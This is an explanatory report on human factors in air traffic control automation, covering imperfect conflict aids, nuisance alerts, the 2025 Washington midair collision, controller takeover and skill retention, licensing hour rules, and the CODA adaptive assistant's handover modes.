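Participants resolved far fewer conflicts the first time the aid failed. Half of them had a side view of the traffic that showed altitudes, and their performance fell much less. In *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display* (2021), Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues estimate that the better awareness this view provided offset the loss by 30%. The aid improved conflict resolution by 13.7% and cut workload by 46.4% compared with working by hand.

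The 2016 experiment found no harm to performance in the unreliable blocks, which seems inconsistent with a large loss on the first failure. Averaging probably explains some of the difference. Suppose people resolve 80% of conflicts by hand, 95% when the aid is right and 65% when it is wrong. If the aid is wrong once in six times, as in the experiments that Wickens pooled, they resolve 90% overall. The unreliable aid then looks better than no aid, even though people resolve 15 percentage points fewer of the conflicts where it is wrong than they would by hand.

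An imperfect aid can make the sector safer overall while adding a kind of accident that would not have happened without it. Whether the aid is worthwhile to a provider depends on how often it fails and how serious the failures are. Wickens gives a rule of thumb that an aid needs to be about 75% reliable to be better than working by hand, but this rule is based on average performance, so a provider cannot use it to decide how much risk to accept from rare failures.

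*Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control* (Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues, 2017) reports that the aid and the side view helped both novices and professional controllers. This makes it less likely that only students benefit from imperfect advice.

In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026) had 20 professional controllers in Toulouse handle a simulated sector with more than fifteen aircraft at a time and up to three simultaneous conflicts. The controllers worked for eight minutes with a high level of automation, eight with tools like today's, and eight with the high automation restored but faulty. In the faulty phase, the system marked some aircraft as managed when it had done nothing to separate them, and it listed future conflicts that made no sense.

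A supervised AI agent could fail in the same way, and a controller who saw the "managed" mark would have a reason to look elsewhere. But Borghini and colleagues designed the study to model mental states from brain activity, and their performance score does not count missed conflicts:

performance = (expert's rating / controller's own rating) × (1 / reaction time)

The reaction time is how quickly the controller answered a pop-up question about her own work. If an expert gives two equally quick controllers the same rating, the one who thinks she did badly scores higher than the one who thinks she did well. All the controllers also used the faulty automation last, so tiredness and practice could have affected the comparison between phases. A provider would still need to know how many falsely marked conflicts controllers caught.

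### When the highlighting fails

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) compared failures of detection with failures of resolution. Its 192 participants looked for conflicts in a laboratory version of air traffic control, so the results are not evidence about licensed controllers. Some had highlighting that marked conflicts and near misses, but had to resolve the conflicts by hand. Others had automation that resolved conflicts for them, and some had both. The automation failed once.

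| Automation available | What failed | How often people missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution only | Resolution | Baseline for comparison |
| Both | Resolution only | 8 percentage points less than baseline |
| Both | Both | 15 points more |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points more |

Participants with working highlighting also noticed a failed resolution 23.6 seconds sooner than those without highlighting. If the four groups were equal in size, the 8-point difference represents only about four people, but the 42-point difference represents about twenty. Bowden and colleagues conclude that people relied too much on the highlighting to tell them where to look.

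The 42-point difference fits poorly with the best-known theory in this field. Wickens compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. The more of the task a system does, the more it helps when it is right and the more it hurts when it fails. He and colleagues found this pattern when they pooled earlier studies and again in an experiment with a simulated robotic arm, where an autopilot that followed a wrong path caused more trouble than a guidance line showing the same path. In Bowden's experiment, though, people missed the failure most often with the automation that did less.

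One reason may be that a guidance line running into a table is visible, while an unmarked pair of aircraft in conflict looks like a harmless pair. The participants with highlighting alone also had to solve the conflicts themselves, which may have left them less time to search. Designers therefore probably can't judge how much harm a system's failures will cause from how much the system does, unless they also consider what the controller will see when it fails.

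The case where both kinds of automation fail is especially relevant to AI advisories. If a tool uses the same predicted routes to detect conflicts and recommend solutions, one forgotten turn can make both functions fail. Highlighting is a useful check on the advice only if it still works when the advice is wrong.

### Why people miss the errors

Researchers usually offer four explanations for why people miss automation failures: they look elsewhere, they don't expect a rare failure, they have learned that the system is reliable, or they lack time to check. These explanations overlap, because a reliable system fails rarely and gives a busy controller good reason to look at something else.

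Attention has the broadest support. Wickens uses a model called SEEV to predict where people look:

tendency to look = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much something stands out, and effort is how much work it takes to move the eyes to it. Expectancy is how likely the person thinks something is to happen there, and value is how much it matters. A conflict that the probe has missed has low salience because nothing marks it, and low expectancy if the probe has caught every other conflict that day. Finding it has very high value, but the other three factors can outweigh that.

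Bowden's results fit this model well, although they are based on what people detected rather than where they looked. In the studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled, people's awareness of the situation fell as automation did more. Wickens calls this effect significant but weak, and warns that the correlation does not prove lost awareness causes poor responses to failure.

Surprise also appears to matter. Wickens argues that the first failure is the worst because people don't expect it at all, and the pooled results are consistent with this. The evidence would be stronger if the same people had improved over a series of equally difficult failures. Even then, a control room could not rely on controllers learning from repeated failures, because the first one might cause an accident.

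The evidence that people accept more wrong advice from a system that has been more reliable is weaker than commonly believed. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment with novices, people with the more transparent display rejected 76% of wrong advice from the less reliable adviser, compared with 65% from the more reliable one. Reliability had no significant effect with the less transparent display or overall. The effect was clearer in an earlier experiment they describe, which used a simulated swarm of vehicles. People accepted more wrong advice from a 90% reliable system than from a 70% reliable one, and more often accepted advice without checking it.

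Even if reliability makes people less careful, a more reliable adviser may still be safer. If the 65% and 76% figures applied to advisers that were wrong 10 and 35 times in 100, people would let through about 3.5 errors from the better adviser and 8.4 from the worse one. They would miss a larger share of the better adviser's errors, but fewer in total because it would make far fewer.

Checking less can also be a sensible use of time. A controller who spends 10 seconds checking each of 1,000 advisories spends nearly three hours in total. If she catches 60% of the wrong ones, each error caught takes about five and a half minutes of checking when 50 advisories are wrong, and about 56 minutes when only 5 are. She could have spent that time watching other aircraft, so it would be somewhat unfair to call her complacent for checking less in the second case. It would be better to find out which advisories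 are more likely to be wrong and focus her checks on those.

Time pressure may also make controllers more likely to follow wrong advice, but the evidence for this is less direct. MUFASA's controllers accepted more advice in busy traffic, but all the advice was safe, so the result does not show that they missed errors. In Trapsilawati's 2016 experiment, the aid's benefits held in both medium and heavy traffic. To isolate the effect of time pressure, researchers would have to give controllers the same wrong advisories at different traffic levels and count how many they followed.

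Some standard examples of lost attention come from pilots, such as the China Airlines crew, cited by Wickens, who failed to monitor engine thrust before their aircraft rolled. Such accidents show that trained professionals can stop watching a system that normally works, but not how often they do. Pilots also monitor one aircraft, while controllers must decide which of many pairs of aircraft to check again. Professional training did not remove under-reliance either, since the pilots in the icing experiment described earlier rejected sound advice when the system reported low confidence.

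### Why a good alert can be mostly false

Conflicts are rare, so even an accurate system may produce mostly false alerts. Let p be the share of aircraft pairs that are really in conflict, h the share of those that the system flags, and f the share of harmless pairs that it flags by mistake. The probability that an alert is true is

ph / [ph + (1 − p)f]

Suppose a conflict-detection system examines 10,000 pairs of aircraft, 10 of which are in conflict. It flags 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, or about 50 pairs. Only 9 of its 59 alerts, about 15%, are true. A vendor could still truthfully advertise 99.5% accuracy, because the system judged about that share of all pairs correctly, but a controller would mainly notice the false alerts.

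Field data show that false and unnecessary alerts are common. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) measured how long alerts lasted, how often controllers responded and when. From this they estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route centres and 44% in terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports, were nuisances. They also estimated that 91% of en-route warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisances.

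In an extreme case from upper airspace in West Africa, experts reviewed all 315 short-term conflict alerts from an 11-month period and judged 313 of them false (*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, 2024). The paper gives this as 99.9%, but 313 of 315 is 99.4%. A controller who ignored every alert would have been right about those 313 but would also have ignored the two real alerts.

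### Whether controllers stop responding

Many people expect false alarms to cause a "cry wolf" effect, in which operators respond late or not at all to a real alarm because so many earlier ones were false. According to Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, research in health care and systems monitoring had linked false alarms to this effect, and some people had partly blamed the effect for aircraft collisions.

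The team looked for the effect among working controllers by examining radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts, as reported in the conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009). For each alert, they recorded whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, how long the response took and whether the aircraft lost separation.

The researchers classified 47% of the alerts as false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and those facilities did not have more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert went off. This suggests they were already following the traffic and did not depend on the alert to find conflicts.

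This is the best evidence on the question because it comes from real work, where controllers were responsible for the outcome. However, the facilities may have differed in traffic, staffing or airspace, any of which could have hidden an effect. Radar tracks show what aircraft did, but not whether a controller noticed an alert or dismissed it after a glance. No effect was visible at false-alert rates around one half, but a provider can infer little from that about a system whose alerts are false 99% of the time.

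The West African study provides evidence about that system's alerts, but its concern about behaviour is only about what could happen. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* points to a danger when frequent false conflict alerts have the same sound as other alarms. A controller might learn to disregard the sound, even when it signals something else.

Pilots face different rules from controllers when they get false alarms, because they must obey TCAS. James Kuchar of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory told Scientific American that TCAS tends to give false alarms when aircraft fly close together, which they do more often now than in the 1980s. Requiring pilots to obey it protects against dismissing a real warning, but also causes some unnecessary manoeuvres.

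### The alert in the Washington tower

At about 8:48 pm on 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying as American Airlines flight 5342 collided half a mile southeast of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026). All 64 people on the jet and the 3 on the helicopter died. A year later, the board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

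The causes went well beyond the alert. Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) lists among them the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to the approach path and air traffic control's over-reliance on visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of other aircraft by sight. NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy said the arrangement left 75 feet "at best" between a helicopter and an airliner, according to Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026). Controllers at the tower had repeatedly warned the FAA about the lack of separation, but it had not acted.

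*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026) presented the investigators' findings on human performance to the board. One controller was handling both the airport's local traffic and the helicopters, and had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the accident. Traffic eased when one or two helicopters left, then increased again about 90 seconds before the collision.

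The controller expected the helicopter crew to see the jet and avoid it. Visual separation had worked many times before, which strengthened this expectation and made it harder to notice when it was wrong. Darkness also made it harder to recognise a slowly developing conflict. Past reliability has a very similar effect on people who supervise automation, but here the controller was relying on a procedure and the crew's eyesight.

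The conflict alert did go off. An early account in Scientific American said it gave at least 20 seconds' warning and that controllers had tried to notify both aircraft. The NTSB later found that the controller should have issued a safety alert, an explicit warning to the pilots, in the final moments. There was little time for much else, since a clearance and its readback take 15 seconds on the rough timings used earlier. That would have left about 5 seconds to understand the situation and choose an instruction.

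Investigators found that the conflict alert used both sound and a visual signal, but that neither changed with the severity of the conflict. Alerts were common at the tower, and Wilson describes desensitisation as "a concern", but this does not establish that the controller ignored the alert because earlier ones had been false. The investigators concluded that clearer cues about severity would help controllers assess alerts with less mental effort and respond faster, and they proposed two recommendations to the FAA.

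The accident is consistent with the finding that en-route controllers showed no cry-wolf effect. Those controllers often acted before the alert because they were keeping the aircraft apart themselves. In Washington, the controller had made the helicopter crew responsible for separation and had less reason to keep managing the two aircraft. When helicopters routinely pass close to airliners by sight, an alert based on distance will probably also go off often for aircraft whose pilots can see each other, so controllers will get the same alert for a routine crossing as for an imminent collision.

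Alerts that vary with the danger could help to separate the two. FAA human-factors researchers have recommended changes to how alerts work and are displayed. For cockpits, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* calls for more research on "likelihood alerting", in which the signal reflects how probable a conflict is.

Grading alerts can also cause over-reliance, because a controller may pay too little attention to an alert with a low grade. In the uninhabited-vehicle experiments, the students who saw confidence labels caught fewer wrong recommendations when the label was "highly confident". If an alerting system graded a real conflict as minor, a controller watching a dozen other aircraft could easily leave it until last.

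## Taking over from automation, and keeping the skill to do so

A controller who rejects one wrong advisory is still controlling the traffic herself. But if an AI agent has been controlling it and then stops working or starts making mistakes, she has to take over a sector in which she issued few of the clearances. How well she does this depends on how closely she has followed the traffic that day and how much she has controlled traffic by hand in recent months.

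### How a controller goes out of the loop

Suppose an AI agent has run a sector correctly for 40 minutes. With nothing to correct, the controller looks at each aircraft less often. People normally become less attentive during monotonous work. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri et al., 2020) cites a study in which people's detection of targets fell by 15% within half an hour.

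As the controller scans less, her picture of the traffic goes out of date. She can still read an aircraft's level from its label, but she may not know why the agent put it there or what the next sector's controller expects. If the agent fails to separate two airliners, she will probably notice later than if she had planned their paths herself.

Sebastiani and colleagues distinguish failing to detect a problem from failing to understand it. A controller who sees two airliners converging may still not know whether the agent has missed them or will turn one of them in a minute. She also has to check the aircraft around them before she gives a clearance, which slows her first action.

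These delays add up. In the earlier crossing example, if the controller notices the conflict a minute late and needs another 30 seconds to understand it, the 15-degree turn leaves the aircraft 5.2 miles apart at their closest point of approach instead of 7.4.

Researchers have measured the two ends of this sequence better than the middle, where Wickens's pooled studies showed only a weak effect on awareness.

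Loss of skill is a different problem, although it can look the same from outside.

| | Out of the loop | Loss of skill |
|---|---|---|
| Develops over | Minutes | Months or years |
| What the controller lacks | A current picture of this traffic | Practice in building a picture and acting on it |
| What would help at the moment of takeover | A briefing and time to look | Very little |
| What would help beforehand | Staying involved in the traffic | Regular controlling by hand |

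Even a highly skilled controller can lose track of the traffic, or go "out of the loop", on her first day with an AI agent. A controller who has watched every aircraft closely but has not resolved a conflict by hand for six months may see exactly what is wrong and still choose a poor clearance because she is out of practice. A provider could tell the two problems apart in a simulator by briefing controllers thoroughly before they take over. Anyone who was still slow would probably need more practice.

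### Students taking over from two kinds of automation

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues at the University of Western Australia tested how quickly people step in when automation misses a conflict (*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, 2025). The 204 participants were undergraduates, with an average age of 21. Each had about an hour of training and manual practice, then ran a simulated sector with automation for three half-hour sessions. The sector usually held about eight aircraft.

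Half the students had a lower degree of automation, which highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would pass safely. The student had to decide which pairs were in conflict. The other half had a higher degree of automation, which resolved conflicts itself. As soon as the student accepted the second aircraft of a conflicting pair into the sector, the software raised one of them by 1,000 feet and logged the change.

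Both kinds of automation failed without warning on the same six of the 30 conflicts. The highlighting did not appear, or the aircraft did not climb, and an alarm sounded only if the student let the two aircraft lose separation.

| Measure | Students whose automation resolved conflicts, compared with those who had highlighting |
|---|---|
| Share of missed conflicts they caught | No significant difference (p = 0.14) |
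| Time to resolve the ones they caught | 12.1 seconds longer (p < 0.01) |
| Safe pairs they treated as conflicts | Fewer |
| Trust in the automation | Higher |
| Workload | Slightly lower, but not significantly (p = 0.08) |
| Fatigue | No significant difference |

A twelve-second delay is modest when a conflict is five minutes away, but it matters much more if the controller is already late. In the crossing example, it would cut the distance at the closest point of approach from 5.2 miles to 4.9, just below the minimum.

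The delay fits the theory that people cope worse with a failure when the automation has been doing more. But the theory also predicts more missed conflicts, and the students with the higher degree of automation did not miss significantly more. In Bowden's experiment, people with highlighting alone did worst, which goes against the theory, perhaps because the automation failed only once. In this study, the automation failed on one conflict in five, so the students had good reason to keep checking, whichever kind they had.

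### What predicted a good takeover

The simulator paused every three minutes, and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues averaged each student's last two sets of ratings before a failure and compared the result with that student's usual level.

Students were less likely to catch a missed conflict when they felt busier or more tired than usual, and more likely to catch it when they trusted the automation more than usual. The table shows how one extra point would affect someone who normally catches 80% of missed conflicts. The calculation assumes the 80% figure and treats the published effects as odds ratios, as is usual for such models.

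| One point above the student's own average | Published effect | Chance of catching the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 1.75 times less likely | 70% |
| Fatigue | 1.40 times less likely | 74% |
| Trust in the automation | 1.36 times more likely | 84% |
| Engagement | No significant effect | 80% |

Students who felt busier than usual caught fewer failures, even among those whose automation resolved conflicts. This fits poorly with a common explanation of the out-of-the-loop problem, that people with highly automated systems have too little to do and stop paying attention. Having too little to do may still cause trouble over a long quiet shift, but this experiment does not support the idea that making supervisors busier would help.

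The trust result is hard to interpret. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that students whose trust rose had learned to predict what the automation would do. But in the team's earlier experiment, which also had 102 students using the automation that resolved conflicts, students responded more slowly after their trust rose. Extra fatigue also seemed to make students there respond faster if they were not very tired. Neither result appeared again in 2025, so a provider should not yet use trust or fatigue ratings to decide when a controller is fit to take over.

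About 85% of the variation in how fast students responded was from one failure to another for the same student, rather than between students. Some of this was presumably because some conflicts are easier to spot than others. Still, the result suggests that choosing people who are good at taking over would solve only part of the problem.

### From students to controllers

These students had never controlled real traffic and lacked a licensed controller's scanning habits, but they also had less to do. When a student clicked on two conflicting aircraft, the simulator automatically made one of them climb, so the student did not have to choose between a turn and a new level, check the solution against other traffic, speak to a pilot or contact the next sector. The 12 seconds therefore mostly reflect slower detection, and a controller could lose more time on those later steps.

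The pauses may also have kept students better informed than a supervisor would be. The aircraft stayed on the screen during each pause and the questions had no time limit, so a student could study the frozen traffic ten times per session.

The automation kept working after each failure, so nobody had to take back a whole sector. The experiment also had no group working by hand throughout, so it shows that one kind of automation led to slower responses than another, but not how much either slowed students compared with no automation. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure what the students knew about the traffic, and they call for tests with experts in more realistic simulators.

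### Eight minutes of help, eight without it and eight with faulty tools

Borghini and colleagues' study of controllers using faulty automation comes closer to real work. The twenty controllers had an average age of 28, and the team excluded three from the brain activity analysis because of corrupted data.

In the first eight minutes, controllers had advanced tools. One slightly adjusted the speeds of conflicting aircraft to keep them apart and marked them with a clock symbol. Others listed upcoming conflicts, highlighted whichever aircraft was calling, and hid details of irrelevant aircraft. Controllers could also message 60% of the traffic by data link instead of speaking. They lost all of these tools in the second phase and got them back with faults in the third.

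The change after the first eight minutes most resembles a takeover, because controllers lost their help while traffic stayed heavy. Borghini and colleagues found no significant difference between the three phases in the performance score (p = 0.15), controllers' self-ratings (p = 0.52) or expert observers' ratings (p = 0.10).

They suggest that controllers always try to do their best, whatever the situation. That may be true, but there are other explanations. Eight minutes is a short time in which to lose track of a sector, and the heavy traffic would have kept the controllers involved. Twenty people may also be too few to reveal a moderate effect. An average over eight minutes would hide a controller who was lost for the first 20 seconds and then recovered, and those are the seconds that matter in a takeover.

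### What brain activity can show

The team recorded EEG from sixteen electrodes and used the strength of different brain rhythms to calculate five indices, which they named workload, attention, vigilance, stress and effort. They then measured how well each index's recent values predicted the others, and combined the results into one number, the area of a pentagon. A larger area means the five indices are more closely connected.

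This area did not differ significantly between the phases either (p = 0.33). When Borghini and colleagues instead compared each controller's best and worst moments, the average area was 0.11 at the best and 0.07 at the worst (p = 0.009). The area and the performance score had a minute-by-minute correlation of 0.5.

The correlation is weak evidence about taking over, because the performance score does not count missed conflicts. The phase with faulty automation took up a third of the time but contained only 16% of the worst moments. Either the controllers handled the faults well or the score was not sensitive to them. The workload and effort indices also overlap, since the team used the same frontal rhythm to calculate both. Borghini and colleagues call the findings exploratory and warn that picking extreme moments can exaggerate a difference.

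EEG is more promising for detecting a slow decline in alertness. Sebastiani and colleagues recruited fourteen Italian controllers to supervise simulated traffic based on Munich airport, though the analysis seems to include only ten. For 45 minutes the automation did nearly everything, and the controllers had to step in only if aircraft lost separation. An EEG index of vigilance fell significantly from start to end. It also fell in a second 45-minute run, in which the system handed tasks back to controllers when their brain activity suggested low vigilance.

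The team had checked a version of the index against reaction times in a laboratory test. Thirteen students pressed a key whenever a red circle appeared, and they were significantly slower by the ninth minute than in the first. The index fell as reaction times rose, but the correlation was only −0.24, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation in each student's speed.

For the controllers, the team trained the index by labelling the first five minutes of a separate 15-minute run as high vigilance and the last five as low. The index may therefore partly measure how long someone has been on the task. Nobody tested whether controllers with a low index missed more conflicts or took over more slowly.

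Unlike questions, EEG can run continuously without interrupting the controller. But it cannot show whether she knows which two aircraft are converging, because how alert she is doesn't determine whether she is looking at them. To find out whether a controller is ready to take over, researchers have to withdraw the automation without warning, ask what she knows about the traffic, and time her first correct clearance.

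### Ways to keep controllers ready

Procter and Rouncefield suggest that rotating roles, continuing to control traffic by hand, and training in an agent's methods and limits may help controllers keep their skills, but they did not test any of these. The experiments so far lasted minutes or hours, which is too short to show how much skill a controller loses over months of supervising automation or how much practice would prevent the loss.

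The strongest evidence is for keeping part of the task manual. The students who had to judge conflicts themselves responded 12 seconds faster when the highlighting failed. However, they also raised more false alarms, and automation saves less labour when some of the work stays manual. It also matters which task stays manual, because a controller who resolves every conflict by hand but waits for the software to find them gets no practice in searching for them.

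Regularly controlling traffic by hand is the obvious way for controllers to keep their skills. A provider would be tempted to schedule this practice on quiet nights, when it costs least, but that would do little to prepare controllers for a harder takeover, such as one during a thunderstorm. If the provider has used the agent to justify more traffic in each sector, it will also have to restrict traffic or open more sectors during manual sessions in busy periods. The provider should include the cost of these sessions in the business case for the agent from the start.

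Rotating controllers between supervising and controlling could deal with both problems, depending on how often they switch. Switching from week to week would give everyone practice but would not keep anyone alert through a long session. The decline that Sebastiani and colleagues recorded within 45 minutes suggests shorter spells of supervision, though they did not compare spells of different lengths. Each switch also has a drawback, because the incoming controller has to build a picture of the traffic from scratch.

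In failure training, controllers experience the agent's mistakes in a simulator before they meet them at work. Wickens's finding that the first failure is the worst is a good reason for it to happen in a simulator. Faults like those in Toulouse, where the system marked aircraft as managed and did nothing, would make useful exercises because the display gives the controller false reassurance. Trainers would need to vary the faults, because a controller who has practised only one kind may look for that one and miss another. It is also uncertain how long the benefit would last once the controller had gone back to months of watching an agent work correctly.

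### The rule on minimum hours

Aviation authorities already require controllers to stay in practice. *Minimum Hours in Position*, an article on air traffic control safety, describes such requirements as protection against eroding skills and outdated knowledge. Procter and Rouncefield put the UK minimum at 14 hours a month but give no source.

The principle is correct, but the rule on renewing a controller's qualification for a sector does not contain the 14-hour figure. The UK version of *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/340* (2015) requires "a minimum number of hours as defined in the unit competence scheme". This scheme is a local plan for keeping controllers competent. The controller must also do refresher training and pass an assessment, and the qualification lasts no more than three years. The 14 hours therefore probably come from the schemes of particular units.

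The EU's current rules work the same way. EASA sets them out, with guidance, in *ATCO.B.001 Student air traffic controller licence*. Each provider writes its scheme and the authority approves it. The scheme must set a minimum number of hours over a period of up to a year, and it cannot allow a controller to go more than 90 days without working the sector. Under the guidance, assessors should judge practical skills in live traffic. The start date of an amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, is deferred to give providers time to adapt their schemes.

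### Should supervising an agent count?

As worded, these rules might count time spent supervising an agent. They count the hours in which a controller exercises "the privileges of the licence", meaning that she provides an air traffic control service. A controller who supervises an agent and is responsible for the sector is arguably doing that, even if she issues no clearances.

Like a controller supervising automation, an instructor watches a trainee control the traffic and has to take over if it goes wrong. EASA lets instructing time count for at most half of the hours a controller needs to renew her qualification. Under this rule, watching only partly substitutes for controlling traffic.

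Suppose the minimum is 14 hours a month. A controller spends 80 hours at her sector, but the agent runs it for 72 of them, so she controls traffic by hand for 8.

| How the provider counts supervision | Hours credited | Meets the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 80 | Yes |
| For up to half the minimum, as for instructors | 15 | Yes |
| Not at all | 8 | No |

If supervision counted in full, she could qualify without ever separating two aircraft herself, which would make the rule almost meaningless. Even the instructors' limit would cut the minimum time she must control traffic by hand from 14 hours to 7.

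There is also a case for being stricter with agents than with trainees. Trainees often make mistakes, which an instructor has to anticipate, explain and sometimes correct on the spot. A good agent would give its supervisor far fewer reasons to think through the traffic. An agent that made many mistakes would give its supervisor better practice, but the provider would have little reason to use it.

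Supervising the agent is nevertheless a separate skill. A controller who has not worked with it for three months may have forgotten how it usually fails, or may not know that its software has changed. It would make sense to set separate minimum hours for supervising and for controlling by hand, with some of the manual hours in busy traffic. Nobody has established what either minimum should be. Hours are only a rough guide to skill, so the provider would also need to test takeovers directly.

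The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance *Air Traffic Controllers* (2024) groups emergencies with abnormal situations, which controllers do not commonly experience and "for which automatic skills have not been developed". If an AI agent ran the ordinary traffic for long enough, separating aircraft by hand could become such a situation for a new generation of controllers.

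## Handing tasks over during a shift: approval, veto and reclaim

A provider could have software take over a few routine tasks when traffic builds up and give them back when it eases, while the controller goes on separating aircraft herself. This arrangement falls between having the controller do everything by hand and having her only supervise. Researchers call such automation adaptive if the system decides when tasks move, adaptable if the user decides, and hybrid if either can.

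The European project CODA (Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant) designed a hybrid arrangement for en-route controllers. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the project ran from September 2023 to February 2026, cost about €2.1 million and included IFATCA among its partners. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant's rules and display. The researchers regard it as an early exploration rather than a mature system at EASA's level 2B, and they report expert controllers' opinions of the design, not its performance.

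### Which tasks the assistant may take

CODA may support a task only if the task meets five conditions. It must not create or change a clearance that keeps aircraft apart, and it must not immediately affect the distance between them. Its duration and consequences must be limited. The controller must be able to see, interrupt and reverse what CODA is doing. The surrounding traffic and coordination must not make the handover ambiguous.

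A controller can usually hand the AI tasks such as changing an aircraft's transponder code (the number that identifies it on radar), assigning a standard arrival route, preparing a transfer to the next sector, or reminding her to pass on routine information such as air pressure. She keeps conflict detection, emergencies, holding clearances and every heading, level or speed instruction that separates aircraft. She also keeps all tasks for any flight in a detected or suspected conflict.

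The same speed instruction can fall on either side of this boundary. Suppose two airliners are at the same level on the same route, 12 miles apart, and the one behind is 20 knots faster. The gap shrinks by a mile every three minutes and would reach the 5-mile minimum in 21 minutes. If the controller slows the rear aircraft by 20 knots so that both arrive evenly spaced at the next sector, she is managing flow. If she gives the instruction two minutes late, the spacing is slightly uneven.

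With only 6 miles between the aircraft, the controller gives the pilot the same instruction, in the same words, to keep the aircraft separated. The pair will reach the minimum in three minutes, so a two-minute delay would leave the controller only one.

The change does not happen at any particular distance, and the software cannot always determine what an instruction is for. Veyrié and colleagues give examples of plans that CODA might have no information about. A controller may be holding back an instruction to keep her options open for the arrival sequence, waiting for a readback, or negotiating with the next sector. She may also expect two aircraft to interact when no tool has yet listed them as a conflict. Veyrié and colleagues expect her to reject the handover or take the task back in such cases.

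The boundary also depends on conflict detection, which isn't CODA's responsibility. CODA still needs conflict information to identify which flights to leave alone. If a forgotten turn has made the conflict probe's output wrong, CODA could treat a separation instruction as a flow instruction.

In the prototype, this mistake would not by itself send a clearance to a pilot. When CODA "takes" a task, the task's card moves to the assistant's side of the display and CODA manages it from there. Veyrié and colleagues do not authorise CODA to issue separation clearances or speak freely to pilots. A provider that later connected the assistant to a data link would have to reconsider these limits.

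### Informing, asking and starting

CODA has three modes, which differ mainly in who starts a handover and what happens if the controller doesn't respond.

| Mode | What CODA does | If the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors the traffic and informs her | She keeps the task |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking a task and waits for approval | She keeps the task |
| Proactive-Strong | Gives notice, then takes the task unless she vetoes it | CODA takes the task |

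Veyrié and colleagues chose three modes as a compromise, because a controller might lose track of which mode was on if there were more, and two would not have distinguished asking for a task from taking it.

A handover normally covers one task, one flight or a group of similar tasks that the controller selects. Turning on Proactive-Strong therefore does not hand over the whole sector, but it does change what the controller's silence means for every eligible task in that sector.

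### How CODA picks a mode

The switching rule uses three indices. The traffic index covers the number of aircraft, their density and how their paths converge. The task-load index covers the routine jobs waiting for the controller and her recent actions at the workstation. The mental-state index is based on sensor estimates of workload, stress, fatigue and vigilance, and a higher value means she needs more support.

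CODA rates each index as low, medium or high, or 1, 2 or 3, once for the present and once for the near future. It then calculates a score for each:

S = wc × current + wp × predicted

The two weights, wc and wp, add up to 1. A larger wp makes CODA act earlier but also rely more on its predictions.

The highest of the three scores determines the mode, because an average would hide a problem that appears in only one score. If traffic scored 3 and the other two scored 1, the average would be about 1.7, which looks like a fairly quiet sector.

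CODA has separate thresholds for moving up and moving down, and the score must stay past a threshold for a minimum time before the mode changes. Otherwise, a score hovering around a single threshold could switch the mode every few seconds. The move to Proactive-Strong also requires CODA's confidence in the mental-state estimate to be high enough.

Veyrié and colleagues do not prescribe values for the weights or thresholds, which they expect to vary with local practice. The following ones are invented for illustration:

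| Setting | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Weight of the current value | 0.4 |
| Weight of the predicted value | 0.6 |
| Enter Proactive-Light | Score of 2.0 or more for one minute |
| Return from Proactive-Light to Manual | Score of 1.5 or less for two minutes |
| Enter Proactive-Strong | Score of 2.6 or more for one minute |
| Return from Proactive-Strong to Proactive-Light | Score of 2.2 or less for two minutes |

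Suppose several aircraft are about to enter a sector, and the controller already has two coordinations and a routine message to deal with.

| Index | Now | Predicted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 2 | 3 | 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6 |
| Task load | 2 | 2 | 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0 |
| Mental state | 1 | 2 | 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6 |

The highest score is 2.6. If the mental-state data are reliable, CODA enters Proactive-Light after one minute. If the clock restarts at each change, it enters Proactive-Strong after another minute. It then tells the controller that it is taking the routine message and gives high predicted traffic as the reason.

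Once the aircraft have arrived, current traffic is high but CODA predicts only medium traffic, so the score falls to 2.4. That is too low to enter Proactive-Strong but not low enough to leave it, so the mode stays the same. When the rush ends and the highest score drops to 1.4, CODA steps down to Proactive-Light after two minutes and to Manual two minutes later.

Suppose a sensor comes loose before the traffic builds up. CODA ignores the mental-state index, but traffic still scores 2.6, so CODA enters Proactive-Light after a minute and cannot go further. The controller has the same number of aircraft and the same tasks waiting, but she has to approve each handover during the busiest few minutes.

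### Two inconsistencies in the rules

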